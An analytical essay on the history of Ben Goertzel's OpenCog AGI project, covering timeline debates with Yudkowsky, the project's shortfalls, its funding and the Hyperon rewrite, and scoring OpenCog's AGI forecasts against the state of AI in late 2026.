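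In the comments, Yudkowsky said that Goertzel had thought he could build an AGI in a few years and still thought so, but that Yudkowsky had never believed this about his own work. Moshe Looks, the creator of MOSES, replied that in 1996 Yudkowsky had claimed the Singularity could come by 2005, given $100 million a year. Yudkowsky admitted this but said he did not remember writing it. He thought there was a chance worth thinking about that AI would appear within five years, but only because he was trying not to be overconfident. He did not think the problem was easy.

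Yudkowsky thought the hard part was scientific understanding, which funding could not produce on a schedule. Goertzel agreed that research problems remained, but in 2010 he described them as the size of a PhD thesis, and he trusted his experience to distinguish them from intractable ones. The criticism of labelled boxes applies only partly to his design, since PLN had explicit formulas and MOSES was a working algorithm. It applies much more to cognitive synergy, because Goertzel supported that idea partly by pointing to the brain.

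In his reply, Goertzel conceded that he had no mathematical proof that OpenCogPrime would work and no rigorous calculation behind his estimate of 3 to 10 years. He wrote that he might be mistaken, but that it would not be a naive or stupid mistake. If the estimate were off by a factor of five (15 to 50 years), he would still consider the work about equally worthwhile. A factor of ten (30 to 100 years) would give him pause, and he would seriously consider turning to brain scanning, quantum computers or a wholly different design. His commitment therefore hardly depended on the forecast. This is reasonable for a researcher choosing a life's work, but it doesn't much help a donor decide whether to fund the next five years of it.

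A similar argument began on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, after OpenCog had published its roadmap. It started when Kruel, in *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, published Goertzel's answer to the question of which charity he would give $100,000 to. Goertzel chose OpenCog, and one reader replied there that he probably overestimated the importance of his own project.

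Joel Pitt, by then working on OpenCog in Hong Kong, told a critic that anyone who looked at the roadmap would see that AGI was not expected in a "few years". The critic found "2019-2021" there and answered that AGI within a decade was a very extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Pitt joked that people had been saying "a decade" since the field began, and asked why now should be any different. Another participant put the chance at about 12%, which he called ambitious but not that extraordinary, and added that people are usually too optimistic about their own timescales.

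One of Pitt's colleagues gave the fullest defence. He separated the claim that the design would work once built and tested from the claim that a team could build and test it within a decade. He supported the first with OpenCog's publications, which offered a mixture of intuition, mathematics and experimental results, and which he considered good evidence though not a formal proof. He supported the second by arguing that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough and could run on existing computers. Yudkowsky and many of the AGI-09 respondents, however, thought that the necessary breakthroughs were still to come. He conceded that nobody could realistically estimate the exact number of years, but said that with adequate funding the work seemed unlikely to need more than about 20.

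## What became of the project and its dates, 2011 to 2026

After 2011, OpenCog did some work towards the virtual characters and humanoid robots in the early stages of its roadmap, but it came nowhere near building the artificial scientist planned for 2018.

OpenCog's developers worked on game characters at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, and from 2013 they supplied software to Hanson Robotics, the company behind the humanoid robot Sophia. According to LittleSis, a database of ties between people and organisations, OpenCog controlled Sophia in trials called "Loving AI", in which the robot acted as a meditation assistant. These trials were the closest the project came to its 2015–2016 goal of robots that work outside the laboratory. But a guided meditation follows a fairly predictable course, so success at it is weak evidence of general intelligence.

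The biomedical work was similarly modest, in that people ran the research and used PLN, the design's reasoning system, as one of their tools. In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues described experiments with PLN in a study of fruit flies that live five to eight times as long as ordinary ones. The researchers had analysed the flies' DNA and wanted PLN to infer which causes of their long life might also apply to people. Probabilistic logic was a sensible choice because there was too little data for the usual machine-learning methods.

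The roadmap had OpenCog building "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2020, but that year several of its developers were considering whether to rebuild the system almost from scratch. The team's ideas for demonstrating its software in 2023 included an assistant that plays Minecraft, which would have fitted the roadmap's first stage, planned for 2011–2012.

It is hard to tell how widely other people used OpenCog. VentureBeat's *SingularityNET talks collaborative AI*, from December 2017, reported that more than 50 companies used it. Goertzel later spoke of "a few practical applications" and admitted that the project had "pretty much failed" to attract the large community its name was meant to suggest. His account is probably more reliable, since he had good reason to favor the larger number.

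After SIAI withdrew, OpenCog's funding came from several sources. LittleSis lists Hanson Robotics, Novamente, the Proteus Foundation, Hong Kong government grants through the Polytechnic University, and SingularityNET, a company Goertzel started in 2017. OpenCog also took money from the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender.

### Why it fell behind

On 27 January 2019, Linas Vepstas published a post on the OpenCog blog about the state of AGI and the project. He compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone can enjoy the sky through binoculars but important discoveries take something like the Hubble telescope. Matt Mahoney, who had asked him about OpenCog's future, followed four days later with a blunter assessment on an AGI mailing list:

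- DeSTIN, the vision system, and MOSES, which evolves programs, never ran on hardware powerful enough for anything beyond toy problems.
- RelEx, the language system, was brittle, struggled with ambiguous sentences and could not learn effectively from ordinary text.
- AtomSpace, the shared memory, scaled poorly across several machines, and nobody had used it to tie the other parts together.
- The system had no base of knowledge to work with, and investors and developers had lost interest.

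Mahoney dated the start of OpenCog to 2009, a year late, but Vepstas, one of the main developers, thanked him for a "very nice post" and thought they were on the same wavelength. His friendly two-line reply did not endorse every item in the post, but he did not object to any of them.

More money could have bought faster computers for MOSES and more programmers for AtomSpace, but it would not have given RelEx a way to learn from text, which required a different method. OpenCog did have a scaling problem. When two developers connected it to Torch, a library for building neural networks, they found OpenCog considerably slower than the networks, especially when the networks ran on graphics chips. According to Goertzel and his co-authors, this was one reason for the rewrite.

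Goertzel answered Mahoney in February 2019. He agreed that OpenCog had attracted less funding and moved more slowly than he had hoped, but he still thought the architecture was sound. He pointed out that neural networks had also been short of money in the 1960s and early 1970s, and that their success looked inevitable only once the funding and hardware had arrived. The comparison shows that an idea can start slowly and still succeed, but it doesn't show that OpenCog would, because the same argument could be made for any idea that never worked.

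In the same message, he predicted that people would not need to type in an AI's knowledge, because it could read the Web once its language processing was good enough. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text, did learn from the Web, but they gained their language ability from that training instead of needing it first. By 2023, Hanson's eldercare robot Grace relied partly on LLMs for conversation, while the old OpenCog handled some of the meaning and memory.

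A developer who had worked on the project for part of 2008 gave another explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2010). He blamed his departure on a "lack of engineering competency and leadership" and some personality clashes, though he still considered Goertzel's ideas fundamentally sound. This is one unhappy ex-colleague's view of the early months, but it fits Goertzel's later admission that OpenCog was never easy to use and had no simple demonstrations for newcomers to build on.

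### What the money bought

The funding explanation became harder to sustain after December 2017, when SingularityNET, which Goertzel ran, sold digital tokens to fund an online marketplace where developers could sell AI services without a central owner. According to the press release that FinSMEs (2017) printed, the sale raised $36 million in about a minute, and the company had capped individual purchases because would-be buyers had offered $361 million. Goertzel wrote in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI* that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions".

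SingularityNET's $36 million was more than the $25 million Goertzel had wanted in 2010 for an AGI toddler. But the company also had a marketplace to build, and it is unclear how much of the money reached OpenCog. Goertzel said in 2019 that the company's AI team was doing "a fair bit" of OpenCog's development.

In February 2025, SingularityNET awarded just over $1 million to 16 outside projects using Hyperon, the rewritten OpenCog (Knowles, 2025, *SingularityNET awards $1 million in global AI grants*). That averages roughly $65,000 per project, or half of one person's annual pay in Goertzel's 2010 budget.

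Lack of money is therefore a fair explanation for the years before 2018 but a weaker one for the years after. It does not fully excuse missing the roadmap, which did not depend on extra funding.

### Hyperon

Hyperon keeps AtomSpace and most of Goertzel's theory of mind but replaces nearly all the code. Its main new feature is a programming language called MeTTa. If a programmer stores the facts that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot, the query "x is a robot" searches for facts that fit the blank x and returns Sophia. AtomSpace holds MeTTa programs in the same form as these facts, so a program can also search and rewrite programs, including itself. Goertzel hoped that such a system would eventually redesign its own mind.

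He had once thought that AGI researchers should resist the temptation to invent a language, since some of them realized after 30 years that they had spent their careers on programming languages. He thought Hyperon was different because the team had already built prototypes and knew what the language had to do.

After the rewrite, PLN still needed a way to choose among a vast number of possible inferences, particularly if it was to prove that a change to its own code would be an improvement. The team proposed recording past inferences and learning which kinds tend to succeed. They noted that this works only after the system has succeeded at least once, and that even one success might be difficult for proofs about its own code. They suggested starting with very simple changes, such as adjusting one parameter.

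The team planned a first test version of Hyperon for around the end of March 2024. The February 2025 grants funded work that included combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, one of the original reasons for building Hyperon. According to RoboticsTomorrow, winners had three to nine months to finish, so the last results were due around the end of 2025. At that point Hyperon was a platform for research, much as the first OpenCog had been in 2008.

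### The bet against large neural networks

Goertzel and his co-authors also argued in 2023 that human-level AGI would "defy achievement via simplistic cognitive architectures". They counted LLMs, and anything centred on them, among these architectures. They said LLMs were bad at complex multi-step reasoning and lacked fundamental creativity, and that Hyperon could help with both.

Three years later, the argument about reasoning looks wrong. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty appeared in the same ten days, as did solutions to several conjectures in combinatorics, some of them from a 16-year-old running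 her own AI pipeline on a laptop. OpenCog's roadmap had scheduled its first theorem-proving experiments for 2015–2016.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra also did well on problems that were new to it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes its results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive worlds that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. This ability to handle unfamiliar problems is close to what Goertzel and his colleagues had meant by the difference between AGI and narrow AI.

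Some evidence still supports his view. Humans chose the problems in November's mathematics and supplied the initial strategies, and a proof checker is the kind of strict logical tool he wanted to combine with learning. The large gap between Astra's two ARC scores also suggests that the system built around a network matters a lot. But these combinations are far from cognitive synergy, because the neural network does most of the processing and the other parts check its output or store its notes.

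The better objection concerns open-ended work, where answers can't be checked automatically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on verifiable ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. A system that cannot yet write an acceptable AI research paper probably falls short of the artificial scientist that OpenCog wanted by 2018. But Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their view gives little support to the idea that neural networks are about to stop improving.

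### Has AGI arrived?

In September 2026, after the release of Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it. The AGI Society, which Goertzel was leading in late 2024, compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests and noted that researchers still do not generally accept any of them. SIAI had made the same complaint before OpenCog's roadmap came out.

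Forecast dates for AGI can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) contrasts two forecasts from 2026. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, defined it as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Under this strict definition, the panel's median date was 2050.

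That date may be too late. The panel answered in April and May, before Astra, and forecasters of this kind have recently expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world politics, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

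Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). He uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the decisive steps even sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

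Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and his co-authors calculate that AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up so soon was under 4% in even their most aggressive model. The estimate covers a single company and is quite uncertain (METR would not be surprised by any overall multiple from 1.3 to 3), so the new forecast could change again. The forecast also depends on AI becoming good at open-ended research, which Kapoor and his co-authors find it lacks the ability to do well.

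Goertzel's own dates are now fairly ordinary. On 1 March 2024 he thought human-level AGI plausible within three to eight years and most likely in 2029 or 2030, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027*. He based this on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's projections, the rapid improvement of LLMs and his own work on Hyperon, but allowed that he might be wrong and that AGI might need a huge quantum computer. Later that year he told TechRadar, in *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*, that he expected it in three to five years, or about 2027 to 2029. His forecast had barely changed since 2008, when he predicted 3 to 10 years with enough funding, but by 2024 he could cite working systems, though other people had built them.

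### Scoring the dates

Whether the forecasts prove correct depends on whether their conditions were met and whether Huang and Brockman are right. The two-decade expectation in the last row summarizes several statements by Goertzel and OpenCog and is not a quotation.

| Forecast | Date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 talks, given a real effort | 2016 | Wrong if the whole field's effort counts, otherwise untested |
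| 2007 talk, given a concerted effort to fund the field | "Quite possibly" by 2020 | No AGI by then, but the wording was loose |
| 2008 comment, given adequate funding for OpenCogPrime | 2011–2018 | Untested |
| 2010 post, AGI toddler for $25 million | About five years after the money | Untested, or wrong by 2022 if the token sale counts |
| 2011 roadmap | 2019–2021 | Wrong |
| Undated FAQ, without massive funding | 2020–2035 | Open, or right if AGI has arrived |
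| Two decades from the launch | January 2028 | Open, or right if AGI has arrived |

The roadmap is the clearest failure because it named its stages and its only real condition was that the design be roughly correct. Missing it is therefore also evidence against the design, though poor engineering could have produced the same result. The predictions in the last two rows could still come true, but that would not support OpenCog's case, because someone else would have built the AGI.

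The Brier score is one way to judge the forecast, which is still open. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Suppose someone at the launch had put the chance of human-level AGI within 20 years at 70%. Their score would be (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if AGI arrives by January 2028, and 0.7², or 0.49, if it does not. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

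The AI Futures Project's deadline, the end of 2027, falls almost exactly on OpenCog's twentieth anniversary. If we use that group's 35–65% estimate as the chance of success, someone who forecast 70% can expect a Brier score between 0.35 and 0.23, and does better than a 50% forecast only if the true chance is above 60%. This slightly understates the forecaster's chances, because outperforming top experts at nearly everything is a higher bar than matching an ordinary person.

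Goertzel's more cautious colleagues also got some things wrong. In the 2009 survey, their median dates for passing the Turing test and for Nobel-quality science were both in the 2040s. The AGI Society already credits earlier GPT models with evidence of passing the Turing test. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a strong candidate for a Nobel prize if there were one for mathematics.
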